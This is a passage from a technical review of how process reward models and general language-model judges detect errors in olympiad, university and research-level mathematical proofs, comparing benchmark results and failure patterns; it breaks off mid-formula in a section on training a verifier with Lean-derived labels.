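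Pandit and colleagues say the PRMs score well below random guessing, but they set chance at 50, which is too high for a task that requires picking one step out of about nine. For nine-step solutions, the best guessing strategy is to reject three quarters of them and pick a step at random in each rejected one, which gives a balanced F1 of 12.5. The best PRM scored three times that. Of the models in the table, only Skywork-PRM-7B and Llama-3.3-70B scored lower than this strategy.

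The easy problems in ProcessBench explain little of the fall from 78.3 to 37.3, because Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B still scored 71.1 on Omni-MATH, its worst subset there. The solutions also aren't much longer than in ProcessBench, where those from OlympiadBench already average almost nine steps. But most problems are now open-ended, stronger models wrote the solutions, and the annotators applied stricter rules. All three changed at once, so we can't tell from the scores how much each contributed.

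Badly chosen thresholds are an unlikely cause, because the researchers picked each PRM's threshold using 100 solutions from Hard2Verify itself, which should favour the PRMs.

However, the PRM scores are less certain than the judges' scores. The judges' percentages are consistent with a test on all 200 solutions, but those of the two Qwen PRMs are consistent only with a test on 100, of which 18 were sound and 82 flawed. A different verdict on one sound solution would therefore change a PRM's TPR by 5.6 points. If the same 100 solutions were used to set the thresholds, the PRM scores are also somewhat too high. Neither problem is large enough to explain GPT-5's lead.

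### Comparison with general models of the same size

The general chat models' scores fell too. The next table compares Alibaba's PRMs with its general models of the same size and generation, using balanced F1 for finding the first error.

| Size | Model | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 billion | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| 72 billion | Qwen2.5-72B | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| 7 billion | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 32.5 |
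| 7 billion | Qwen2.5-7B | 32.6 | 16.0 |

At both sizes, the PRM scored at least twice as high as the general model on Hard2Verify. The larger PRM's lead grew from 17.1 points on ProcessBench to 20.9 on Hard2Verify. At 7 billion parameters, the lead shrank from 40.9 points to 16.5, but the general model's ProcessBench score was already much lower than the PRM's, so it had less room to fall. The step labels used to train these PRMs therefore still help on olympiad proofs.

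The comparison is imperfect because the PRMs belong to Alibaba's line of mathematical models, whereas the judges are its general-purpose models. The mathematical models were worse judges on ProcessBench, where Zheng and colleagues measured 45.5 for the 72-billion-parameter version and 61.2 for the general one, so the PRMs are being compared with the stronger type of judge. The general models' ProcessBench scores also come from a majority vote over eight answers, while their Hard2Verify scores come from a single answer, which may exaggerate the drop between the two benchmarks.

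The PRMs' advantage is less clear when the task is to label every step. The larger PRM beat Qwen2.5-72B in balanced F1, by 35.5 to 26.4, but their balanced accuracy was practically equal, at 55.8 and 56.0. Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller general model, beat both PRMs with a balanced F1 of 47.6. The rule about dependent steps puts PRMs at a disadvantage on this task, so these results are weaker evidence about their ability to find errors.

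Fourteen of the 23 judges scored higher than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B at finding the first error, and all 14 were reasoning models, though the lead was tiny for one of them, Qwen3-14B. None of the six chat models outscored the PRM, not even GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released three months after the PRM. So among general models, only reasoning models have overtaken the best PRMs on olympiad proofs.

Reasoning did not guarantee a better score, though. Qwen3-32B scored 26.8 with its reasoning mode on, lower than either Qwen PRM. Qwen3-8B, a general reasoning model, scored 34.3, slightly above the specialist 7-billion-parameter PRM.

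Newer dedicated verifiers have narrowed the gap. On the whole-solution task, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B had a balanced accuracy of 66.8. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues report 72.8 for a 4-billion-parameter verifier trained on proofs and 63.1 for one trained on PRM800K. They report 81.0 to 86.0 for four commercial judges from 2026.

### The wording of the task

The judges' scores also depend on how researchers ask for the first error. A judge can name it directly, or it can label every step, and the researcher takes the first "no" as the error. When Pandit and colleagues tried both methods with all 23 judges, labelling every step raised balanced F1 for twelve and lowered it for eleven.

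Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most of the commercial models, rising from 52.5 to 62.8, and GPT-5 rose from 69.7 to 75.7. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B dropped from 45.2 to 33.6. Pandit and colleagues suggest that going through every step makes a model check the proof more closely, which helps only if it can judge each step.

With the second method, which is closer to what a PRM does, GPT-5's lead over the larger PRM grows from 32 points to 38. The scores of Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen2.5-7B fall to 10.7 and 9.5, leaving them even further behind the PRMs of their size.

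### Weak judges accept almost everything

Good and bad judges differ almost entirely in how many flawed steps they reject. All 23 judges accepted most of the correct steps, with a TPR for single steps between 84.4% and 98.4%. Llama-3.3-70B, one of the weakest judges, had the highest TPR. The TNR, which is the share of flawed steps rejected, ranged from 10.1% for Llama to 78.7% for GPT-5.

GPT-4.1 accepted 98.2% of the correct steps and 85.9% of the incorrect ones, so its approval is very weak evidence that a step is correct.

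This pattern appears in other tests. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked judges only for a verdict on the whole proof, using Hard2Verify, IMO-GradingBench (a set of human-graded olympiad solutions) and a collection of university-level problems. On all three, strong and weak models had almost the same TPR, but their TNR varied widely. The university-level set is weaker evidence because GPT-5 supplied its labels.

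Huang and colleagues also warn that some proofs labelled correct contain real errors. They reviewed ten proofs from IMO-GradingBench that humans had labelled correct but Gemini 3 Pro Preview had rejected, and found a critical error in eight. If Hard2Verify has similar labelling errors, the measured TPRs of the strongest judges are too low.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026), which tests judges on model-written proofs in advanced mathematics, shows that a judge that does well on one set of proofs can do poorly on another. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B rejected 79.7% of the flawed solutions on Hard2Verify. On AdvancedMathBench it rejected only 38.7% of the invalid proofs, while accepting 95.2% of the valid ones. When rejections counted only if the reason and error location agreed with the experts' notes, its rejection rate on invalid proofs fell to 32.0%, and that of GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning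 setting fell from 73.3% to 55.1%. So even current judges often misidentify the problem in proofs they correctly reject.

Researchers can push a judge the other way by running it several times and counting a step as incorrect if any run flags it. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) did this on Hard2Verify with eight runs of GPT-5.4 mini, a small general model. They found around 90% of the incorrect steps, but each extra run can add false alarms and can never remove one. It is therefore easy to reach a high TNR or a high TPR if the other rate is allowed to fall.

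### How the PRMs fail

PRMs fail differently from weak judges. The table below gives the rates in percent. The judges' first-error rates come from the separate prompt for that task.

| Model | Correct steps accepted | Incorrect steps rejected | Sound solutions accepted | Flawed solutions rejected | First errors located |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4 | 78.7 | 85.7 | 93.7 | 62.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2 | 14.1 | 97.6 | 20.3 | 12.0 |
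| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4 | 10.1 | 97.6 | 16.5 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5 | 22.1 | 55.6 | 78.0 | 28.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 87.1 | 28.0 | 44.4 | 81.7 | 25.6 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 51.6 | 25.5 | 17.6 | 95.9 | 5.5 |

The Qwen PRMs resemble the weak judges on single steps, accepting most steps whether they are correct or not. They are much stricter than those judges on whole solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B rejected almost half of the sound solutions, while Llama-3.3-70B accepted 97.6% of them.

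The two results are compatible because a single low score is enough to reject a solution. The larger PRM accepted 89.5% of correct steps. If its mistakes were independent, it would accept $0.895^9$, or 37%, of sound nine-step solutions. It accepted 55.6%, so its false alarms tend to cluster in the same solutions.

False alarms also make the PRM look better at rejecting flawed solutions than it is. Its rates correspond to rejecting 64 of 82 flawed solutions, but it located the first error in only 23 of those 64. In the other 41, it either missed the first error and objected to a later step, or objected to a correct step. A fair comparison uses GPT-5's labels for every step, which the researcher handles in the same way as a PRM's verdicts. Those labels correspond to rejecting 148 of 158 flawed solutions and locating the first error in 107. When GPT-5 rejected a flawed solution, it located the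 first error 72% of the time, compared with 36% for the PRM.

Skywork-PRM-7B did worse than chance at labelling steps, accepting 51.6% of the correct ones and 74.5% of the incorrect ones. This may be because it gives higher scores to later steps, which are more often incorrect since they depend on an earlier error. It rejected 95.9% of flawed solutions, but it also rejected more than four fifths of the sound ones, so the high rejection rate is not evidence of skill.

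The best PRMs therefore miss most first errors and still raise enough false alarms to reject many good proofs. Lowering the threshold would reduce the false alarms but let more errors through.

### Errors that a judge accepted

Pandit and colleagues give two examples of proof errors that Seed-OSS-36B failed to detect. This reasoning model accepted 97.0% of correct steps and 63.5% of incorrect ones. PRMs give no reasons for their scores, so their mistakes would be harder to study in this way.

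The first is problem A6 from the 2023 IMO Shortlist. In its solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions are equal at one input and then treated them as the same polynomial, with matching coefficients. That does not follow, since $2x$ and $x + 1$ are both 2 when $x = 1$ but have different coefficients. The human annotators rejected the step for this reason, while Seed-OSS-36B accepted it without mentioning the jump from one point to all points.

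The second case, problem A1 from the 2024 Shortlist, asks for all real numbers $\alpha$ such that, for every positive whole number $n$, the sum

$$\lfloor \alpha \rfloor + \lfloor 2\alpha \rfloor + \dots + \lfloor n\alpha \rfloor$$

is a multiple of $n$. Here $\lfloor x \rfloor$ means $x$ rounded down to a whole number. The answer is the even integers, so a proof has to rule out every other number.

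Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that any other $\alpha$ has the form $m + \beta$, where $m$ is odd and $\beta$ lies between 2/3 and 1. The annotators objected that this leaves out numbers where $m$ is even and $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1/3, such as 2.1. That number is easy to rule out, because with $n = 10$ the sum is 111, which isn't a multiple of 10. The proof's conclusion about 2.1 would therefore be right, but the argument is incomplete because it doesn't cover this case.

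The same step relied on Weyl's equidistribution theorem, which describes how evenly the fractional parts of the multiples of an irrational number are spread. The annotators said the solution should also have stated which estimate it took from the theorem and how it chose $n$. Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step despite both gaps.

To catch the error in A6, a verifier has to check whether the evidence supports a claim that general. In A1, it has to check whether the listed cases cover every possibility. Redoing the calculations would not reveal either error. Two hand-picked cases can't show how common such errors are, but Pandit and colleagues report that this judge repeatedly accepted partly justified claims on IMO-level problems.

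Barkallah and colleagues describe a similar error that their system did catch, in a solution to problem 6 of the 2024 IMO. The solution first proved that a set $S$ cannot contain both a number $d$ and its negative $-d$. A later lemma used this as if it meant that all non-zero members of $S$ have the same sign. The set $\{1, -2\}$ satisfies the first statement but not the second.

Their system has a language model rewrite the proof as a series of short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and then checks the modules one at a time. Because the earlier result was written out next to the lemma that used it, the judge could detect that the lemma needed a stronger result. Over all of Hard2Verify, when both methods pooled eight runs, this one found about as many incorrect steps as the ordinary judge and wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps.

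## How well general LLM judges agree with human experts on proofs

GPT-5 beat every PRM on Hard2Verify but still missed more than a third of the first errors. Researchers test such judges by comparing their verdicts with human experts' grades. The best judges agree with experts fairly well on olympiad proofs and less well on university and research proofs. However, the tests differ in how researchers chose the proofs and what they counted as correct, so scores from different levels are only roughly comparable.

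### Olympiad proofs without a reference solution

Much of the evidence comes from two collections of model-written solutions that experts graded from 0 to 7, as at the IMO. IMO-GradingBench has 1,000 solutions to 30 IMO-style problems. ProofBench (not to be confused with ProcessBench) has 435 solutions to 145 problems from the IMO, the Putnam and other contests. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) reports that 34.1% of IMO-GradingBench solutions and 21.6% of ProofBench solutions earned a 6 or 7. A judge that rejected every solution would therefore agree with the experts on about two thirds of the first collection and more than three quarters of the second.

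*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on both collections and on a third, ProofArena. The judges were two commercial models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four smaller open models. They received the problem and the proof but no reference solution or marking scheme. Where the experts had given grades, the study counted only a 7 as correct.

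Averaged over the three collections and three different prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6 for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro at its low reasoning setting. The small models' main weakness was accepting flawed proofs, which they did 13.3 percentage points more often than the commercial models. Their rate of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points. (Naik and colleagues call an accepted flawed proof a "false negative".)

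The small models were also less consistent. Naik and colleagues ran each judge three times on every proof with the same prompt and counted how often all three verdicts matched. The most consistent open model was about 7.6 points behind the least consistent commercial one, and the largest gap was about 25 points. On ProofBench, Qwen3.5-35B gave three matching verdicts for 76.8% of the proofs, so its verdict varied between runs for almost a quarter of them.

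A judge's score depends on the prompt as well as the model. For GPT-5.2, the choice of prompt mattered more than the gap between the best and worst models. One of the three prompts told the judge to grade strictly, step by step. This prompt lowered the balanced accuracy of GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting by 27.3 points, because the model rejected many correct proofs. Naik and colleagues suggest that a judge working step by step can miss the overall structure of a proof. For example, a proof may use a claim in its third line and justify it in the tenth, and a judge that stops at the third line will mark it as an error.

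### How judges miss errors, and how better prompts help

Naik and colleagues also read flawed proofs that the judges had accepted and found two common patterns. Sometimes a judge restated the proof's faulty reasoning in its own words and approved it. In one proof, GPT-OSS-120B accepted an invalid combination of inequalities. Such steps can look routine, but subtracting the true inequality 10 > 0 from the true inequality 5 > 1 gives −5 > 1, which is false. Other times, a judge invented the missing part of an argument and then approved the repaired version, as GPT-OSS-120B did with a proof that left out some cases.

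Different instructions can prevent both mistakes. Naik and colleagues had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, search for prompts that would help GPT-OSS-120B find the errors in 140 flawed proofs from IMO-GradingBench. One resulting prompt makes use of the judge's habit of repairing proofs by telling it to look for the changes that would make the proof correct, and to reject the proof if it needs any. Another tells the judge to look for a simple counterexample to every lemma.

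The search produced twelve prompts. For 137 of the 140 flawed proofs, GPT-OSS-120B found the right error with at least one of them. Naik and colleagues conclude that small models mostly have the mathematical ability to check these proofs but lack the right instructions. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because another language model, GPT-5 Mini, had identified the errors that counted as right, and the researchers checked only 15 of its 140 notes by hand. With the same prompts, Qwen3.5-35B found errors in only 90 of the flawed proofs. Someone with a new proof also wouldn't know which of the twelve verdicts to believe, since the strictest prompts rejected up to 37.3% of the correct proofs.

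The researchers therefore ran a second search for a set of prompts that would also accept correct proofs. The resulting system makes twelve calls to the same model. Five use a general grading prompt, and the other seven each use a specialised prompt, such as one for checking that the proof meets the conditions of every theorem it uses. The system accepts a proof if at least eight of the twelve verdicts are positive. This method raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on ProofBench from 75.5 to 85.2 and its rate of three matching verdicts from 76.8% to 92.0%.

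The variety of the prompts matters as well as the number of calls. Running the best single prompt twelve times was less accurate and gave less consistent verdicts than using varied prompts. Combining all the instructions into one long prompt did about as well as an ordinary prompt. When a judge is unsure about a proof, repeating the same prompt tends to give results near the threshold, while different prompts make the judge examine different parts of the argument.

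On IMO-GradingBench, GPT-OSS-120B with all twelve calls accepted 14% of the flawed proofs and rejected 14% of the correct ones. Whether this is good enough depends on how many of the submitted proofs are correct. If 10 out of 100 were correct, the system would accept about 9 of those and 13 flawed ones, so most of the accepted proofs would be wrong. If half were correct, it would accept 43 correct proofs and 7 flawed ones. GPT-5.2 at high reasoning accepted only 5% of the flawed proofs on the same benchmark, which makes it much more useful when correct proofs are rare.

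### Judges with a reference solution

Graders of contests and benchmarks usually have a correct solution to compare with. Grayzel gave judges one too and asked whether cheap models could then replace expensive ones. A proof passed if it scored 6 or 7, which is slightly more lenient than Naik and colleagues' standard.

On a sample of 200 solutions from IMO-GradingBench, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts' pass-or-fail decision 87.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 85.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.0%. Rejecting every solution would have matched the experts' decision 71.5% of the time. The differences between the three models are within the margin of error, but grading the sample cost \$0.32 with GPT-OSS-120B and \$32.45 with Claude Opus 4.7.

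Grayzel then ran three cheap models on all 1,000 solutions. The rates below follow from the published precision and recall.

| Judge | Passing proofs accepted | Failing proofs rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81.2% | 90.4% | 85.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9% | 81.8% | 85.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 95.3% | 72.2% | 83.8 |
| At least two of the three accept | 91.2% | 83.8% | 87.5 |
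| All three accept | 77.7% | 93.2% | 85.4 |

The judges differ more in strictness than in overall accuracy. Even among proofs that all three accepted, human graders had failed about one in seven. The graders had given 32 of the 45 wrongly accepted proofs a borderline grade of 4 or 5, which the judges could not give because their instructions allowed only 0, 1, 6 and 7.

The judges' ranking is also unstable. GPT-OSS-120B was ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the sample of 200 but behind it on the full collection. On ProofBench, Gemma-4-31B rose from last place to first. Grayzel therefore declines to name a best judge.

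Grayzel suggests that cheap judges caught up because a reference solution left them less to work out themselves. Naik and colleagues found that small models without one were about ten points behind. The two studies used different models, prompts and pass marks, so this comparison is only suggestive. It is also weak evidence about new mathematics, where a judge has no reference solution.

### Partial credit

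Human experts also disagree with each other sometimes. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites an agreement rate of about 90.4% between human graders who only mark contest proofs right or wrong. Grayzel's best judges come close to that rate, although agreement rates from different sets of proofs are hard to compare. Ospanov and colleagues tested the harder task of awarding the right number of points.

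They planted errors, such as unjustified uses of a lemma, in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They meant each error to lower the score by a particular number of points under a marking scheme from MathArena, a public platform that compares models on mathematics. Human experts then graded each of the 48 resulting solutions from 0 to 7.

To measure agreement, Ospanov and colleagues used quadratic weighted kappa:

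$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}.$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the number of solutions to which one grader gave $i$ points and the other $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the number we would expect if each grader gave each grade as often as they actually did, but independently of the other grader. The measure is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Because it squares the differences, a four-point disagreement counts sixteen times as much as a one-point disagreement.

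The two human graders had an agreement score of 0.76. They gave the same grade to 58% of the solutions and were within one point on 85%. Even with a reference solution and the marking scheme, none of the 14 general models in the main comparison reached 0.70, a level sometimes considered acceptable for automatic scoring in education. Without the reference solution or marking scheme, the best model reached only 0.53.

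The extra material raised agreement by 0.06 on average, but it made some smaller models worse, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B. Ospanov and colleagues found that these models often could not follow the reference solution and made things up instead.

Most of the judges examined in detail were too generous. In a single attempt with the marking scheme, Gemini 3 Pro gave an average of 1.35 points too many and Kimi K2.5 gave 2.24 too many, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.69 too few. Gemini's agreement with the experts rose from 0.45 to 0.63 when it first argued for each possible grade and then repeatedly judged which argument was fairest. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, this method was barely better than a simple majority vote.

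These results look worse than Grayzel's partly because the task is different. A judge that gives a 3 where the expert gave a 1 has the points wrong but still correctly fails the proof, so a judge with low agreement here might still work as a pass-or-fail check. The errors are also planted, and all 48 solutions come from six problems, so a few unusual cases could change the results considerably.

### University-level proofs

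University mathematics requires knowing many more definitions and theorems than olympiad problems do. *VerifierBench*, the checking half of *AdvancedMathBench*, contains 888 model-written proofs labelled by experts with doctoral-level training. The problems come from university exams, textbooks and a student contest. The experts read every proof to the end and separated fatal errors, which break the argument, from recoverable ones such as a slip in notation.

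The judges had no reference solution. Their balanced F1 appears below for the verdict alone and for a stricter test in which the judge must also give sound reasons and find the errors the experts found.

| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1, verdict | Balanced F1, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 74.1 | 65.1 |
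| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 73.9 | 63.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.8% | 63.1% | 70.9 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.2% | 38.7% | 55.0 | 47.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 54.4 | 51.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge in the olympiad test by Naik and colleagues, missed more than half of the invalid proofs in VerifierBench. Its balanced accuracy was 71.5, compared with 87.7 on the olympiad proofs. Harder mathematics may explain the drop, but so may the choice of proofs. The researchers had a language model check each proof several times and kept the ones on which its verdicts varied, so the benchmark has few easy cases. The judges would probably do better on an ordinary collection of university proofs.

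A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, decided whether the judges' reasons matched the experts' notes. Its decisions agreed with human ones 96.7% of the time. Comparing reasons with notes is much easier than checking a proof, since the experts have already written down what is wrong.

The strongest judge, GPT-5.5, and the weakest, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, made different mistakes. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict. It often treated conventional omissions or harmless choices of notation as serious errors. These rejections mostly reflect a different standard of rigour, which clearer instructions might correct. GPT-5.5 also accepted 112 invalid proofs, which is more worrying because it failed to act on the errors in them. Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a smaller open model, rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 invalid ones.

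The researchers sorted those missed errors into types:

| Type of error in the accepted proof | GPT-5.5 | Intern-S2-Preview-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, such as an unjustified leap or a circular argument | 74 | 152 |
| Structure, such as an incomplete argument | 25 | 59 |
| Strategy, such as proving the wrong statement | 11 | 34 |
| Assumptions, such as misapplying a theorem | 1 | 5 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

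Almost nine tenths of the errors that GPT-5.5 missed were errors of reasoning or structure. *AdvancedMathBench* concludes that judges struggle to examine an argument as a whole. The counts alone don't establish this, because they leave out the errors that the judges caught. If most invalid proofs contain reasoning errors, most missed errors will be reasoning errors too, even if these are no harder to detect than other kinds.

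General judges aren't the only option for such proofs, as the same researchers trained a dedicated verifier that outscored GPT-5.5 on a held-out sample.

### Grade inflation and differences between fields

In *QEDBench*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had five models write proofs for 272 problems in ten fields, from analysis to graph theory. Forty-eight evaluators spent more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs, each within their own area of research. Seven general models then graded the same proofs with a marking guide for each problem. A grade of at least 0.9 out of 1 counted as a pass.

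The human experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Of the seven judges, DeepSeek-V3 came closest to that rate, passing 72.2%. It passed 39.6% of the proofs the experts had failed and failed 12.3% of those they had passed, but these mistakes largely cancelled out in the total. GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest judge overall, still passed 38.0% of the proofs the experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8% of them.

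A judge can therefore give a fair estimate of how often a model writes correct proofs and still be unreliable on any particular proof. This matters to people who use judges to rank models, and even more to those who rely on a single result.

Bias also varied by field. On average, Llama 4 Maverick graded combinatorics proofs 0.36 higher than the experts did, and Qwen 2.5 Max graded them 0.30 higher. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 graded proofs 0.14 and 0.15 lower than the experts did. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that human specialists accept unstated steps in standard calculations with complex integrals, while the models required every step to be written out. Combinatorial proofs often depend on an original construction, so there are fewer standard patterns to check them against. Making a judge stricter in every field would improve its grades in combinatorics but worsen them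 in complex analysis.

Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick graded slightly more generously when a proof contained more mathematical typesetting, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.16. The researchers found no such effect for GPT-5.2 Pro.

Gonzalez and colleagues also tried a stricter marking guide, which penalised proofs that rely on advanced theorems without deriving them. GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with the human grades fell only from 0.69 to 0.67, and they conclude that better prompts have limited value. Their result doesn't necessarily contradict the large effect of prompts found by Naik and colleagues, who changed how the judge checked the proof rather than which theorems a student may use. The human experts had also graded by the original guide, so a judge that followed the new rule perfectly might have agreed with them less.

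### Finding errors in research proofs

Research proofs are harder to grade because few people can follow any one of them, and the grader may be the first to read it. First Proof, a project led by four mathematicians, tests AI systems on problems that researchers have solved but whose solutions they have not yet published. In the second round, in June 2026, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues gave four AI systems ten problems and received 39 solutions (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026).

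About 30 specialists refereed the solutions much as they would for a journal, without knowing which system had written each one. At least two referees reported on each solution, and the organisers then rated it as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. Seven of the ten problems had at least one solution in the top two categories.

The referees often noted that the solutions gave routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones. Some solutions justified a key claim by "standard arguments" without giving any. Others cited papers that don't contain the result. Such proofs may look correct on the page, so to catch these errors a judge has to recognise which step is hardest and look up the sources.

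Barkallah and colleagues, one of whom also organises First Proof, turned the referees' reports into a test for judges. They left out one system whose proofs had many errors each. Of the remaining solutions, they kept only those that every referee had rated essentially flawless or every referee had rated in need of major revisions, which removed almost half. This left 16 proofs, 3 correct and 13 flawed, with 24 errors in total.

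In one flawed proof, for instance, the AI system had to show that a certain operation reverses a relation between geometric objects. It only stated that the operation does so, and the referees objected that the proof gave no calculation or argument for this.

A plain judge running GPT-5.5 at high reasoning found 54% of the errors, and 76% of its objections matched one that the referees had raised. Barkallah and colleagues' method, which rewrites the proof in short modules before checking it, found 66% with almost the same precision. That is roughly 16 errors, compared with 13 for the plain judge. Running the plain judge several more times hardly helped, so it consistently missed the same errors.

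Both methods could search the web for cited definitions and results, though not the First Proof website. Even so, the best general approach missed about a third of the errors that human referees had found. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, and it includes too few correct proofs (only three) to measure how often a judge would reject one. The filtering also removed many of the cases on which the referees might disagree.

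The same researchers ran a larger test on 100 mathematics papers that their authors later corrected, with 109 known errors in total. In one paper, the authors had defined a set by two equations but checked only one of them in the proof of a lemma, and they later wrote that they no longer knew whether the main result was true. GPT-5.4 mini, a small general model, missed about 40% of the known errors even after eight runs, both as a plain judge and with the modular method. It also raised several other objections per paper. Some of these may be real errors that the authors never mentioned, so the test can't measure false alarms exactly.

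### How people check research proofs by AI

Because LLM judges are this unreliable, experts still decide whether an AI system's research proof counts as correct in tests such as First Proof. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes how the third round, in October 2026, also took account of the work that wrong proofs cause. An incorrect solution could receive a negative score, while a blank page or an admitted partial result received zero.

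Two or three referees again read each solution, which could still count as correct if it had small, easily corrected mistakes. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, a system built by academics on top of public models, solved nine of the ten problems, and GPT-6 Astra solved seven. Another system, Siege, solved three and submitted nothing for five others.

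Open problems need more checking because nobody has a solution to compare with. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a case in which the system solved a problem submitted by one of its developers. Three outside experts judged the result new and the argument "likely correct". The experts and the developer checked the proof in detail later, verifying most of it while preparing it for publication.

MathArena has mostly tried to avoid the problem. It arranged for the official juries of two proof-based university contests in 2025, the Putnam and the Miklós Schweitzer, to grade the models' solutions. It also tested models on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. It has since retired all its contest benchmarks because the best models scored too high and later models might have seen the problems in training.

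The benchmarks that replaced them don't require a language model to judge whether a difficult proof is valid. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Benchmarks* that such judges can be biased and that human grading is slow and expensive. They do use language models for simpler tasks, such as comparing a final answer with the known one, which a judge does correctly 99.65% of the time.

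In another of their tests, a model tries to prove a statement that recent research has shown to be false. Any claimed proof must be wrong, so the judge only needs to check whether the response claims to have one. None of GPT-6 Astra's 168 responses to the August 2026 questions did. The model identified the statement as false in 77 of them and reported that it could not find a proof in the other 91. People have fewer bad proofs to read when a model reports that it failed, but this test doesn't measure how often a model makes mistakes when the statement is true.

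Dekoninck and colleagues use Lean to check complete proofs, so nobody has to trust a judge's opinion of the argument. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means the same as the original, because Lean would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. A team member experienced with Lean compares each statement with its source, and a separate program checks that the model hasn't changed the statement.

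The remaining difficulty is writing the formal proof. In September 2026, the best general model on this test, Claude Opus 5.5, proved 47.2% of 53 recent research results in Lean. The team had chosen results whose proofs could reasonably be written in Lean, and reports that models score near zero without this selection. The models had to find each proof as well as formalise it, so the score doesn't measure how many existing AI proofs Lean could check.

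## The same model trained on different data

The models in the earlier comparisons differ in size, age and training. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed most of these differences by training copies of one small reasoning model, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, on different data for the same number of updates. The copy trained on PRM800K's school-level solutions matched commercial judges on ProcessBench, but was only slightly better than chance at judging IMO-style proofs. The copy trained on proofs did better on those proofs, but still much worse than the commercial judges.

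### How Lean labels a proof written in prose

The LeanPRM project gets its step labels from Lean, which needs neither a final answer nor expert annotators. A language model writes a proof of a given theorem in numbered steps. Each step pairs a sentence of ordinary mathematics with the Lean code that carries it out. For example, in a proof that $2t \le 1 + t^2$ for every real number $t$, the first step is that squares are never negative, so $(t-1)^2 \ge 0$. Its code states the same inequality and cites the library fact that proves it.

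The model writes each sentence together with its Lean code, so a failure in the code can be traced to one sentence. The researchers label every step before the first failure correct, and the failing step and all later ones incorrect. They don't show the model Lean's response, because it would then repair its mistakes, and they don't ask it to make mistakes. The errors are therefore ones that Claude Sonnet 5 and, for an earlier subset, Claude Opus 4.8 made while trying to write correct proofs.

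Lean can also reject code when the mathematics is correct. One attempted proof was meant to show that if $d$ divides $n$, then $2^d - 1$ divides $2^n - 1$. It correctly used the fact that $x - y$ divides $x^m - y^m$, but cited the library theorem in a form that the installed version did not accept.

A second model call therefore reads Lean's error message and classifies the failure. If the mathematics is false or incomplete, it labels the type of error. If only the code is at fault, it may repair the code once without changing the argument, and the repair counts only if Lean accepts it. It discards attempts in which the prose and the code describe different mathematics.

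An attempt at another theorem contains a real error. The model had to find, for any bound $N$, a number $n$ above $N$ with a certain divisibility property, but it chose $n = 1$. This choice is described in the prose as "the weak point of this attempted construction", so a verifier could learn to reject such a step from its wording alone. The researchers removed flawed proofs whose failing step contained phrases such as "does not follow", but this one stayed in.

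They obtained 10,634 usable proofs, with 152,005 labelled steps, from about 17,800 theorems, mostly in algebra, inequalities and number theory. Of these proofs, 6,370 are correct and 4,264 are flawed. They set aside 200 proofs, half of them flawed, as a test called LeanPRM-Bench.

### The reward

The verifier reads only the prose. In training it produces eight responses to each proof, each with step labels and an overall verdict. A formula scores them, and the update makes the responses with above-average scores more likely. Let $R_c$ be the share of correct steps that the verifier labels correct and $R_i$ the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. The reward is

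$$r = 0.7\,R_{\text{step}} + 0.3\,V,$$

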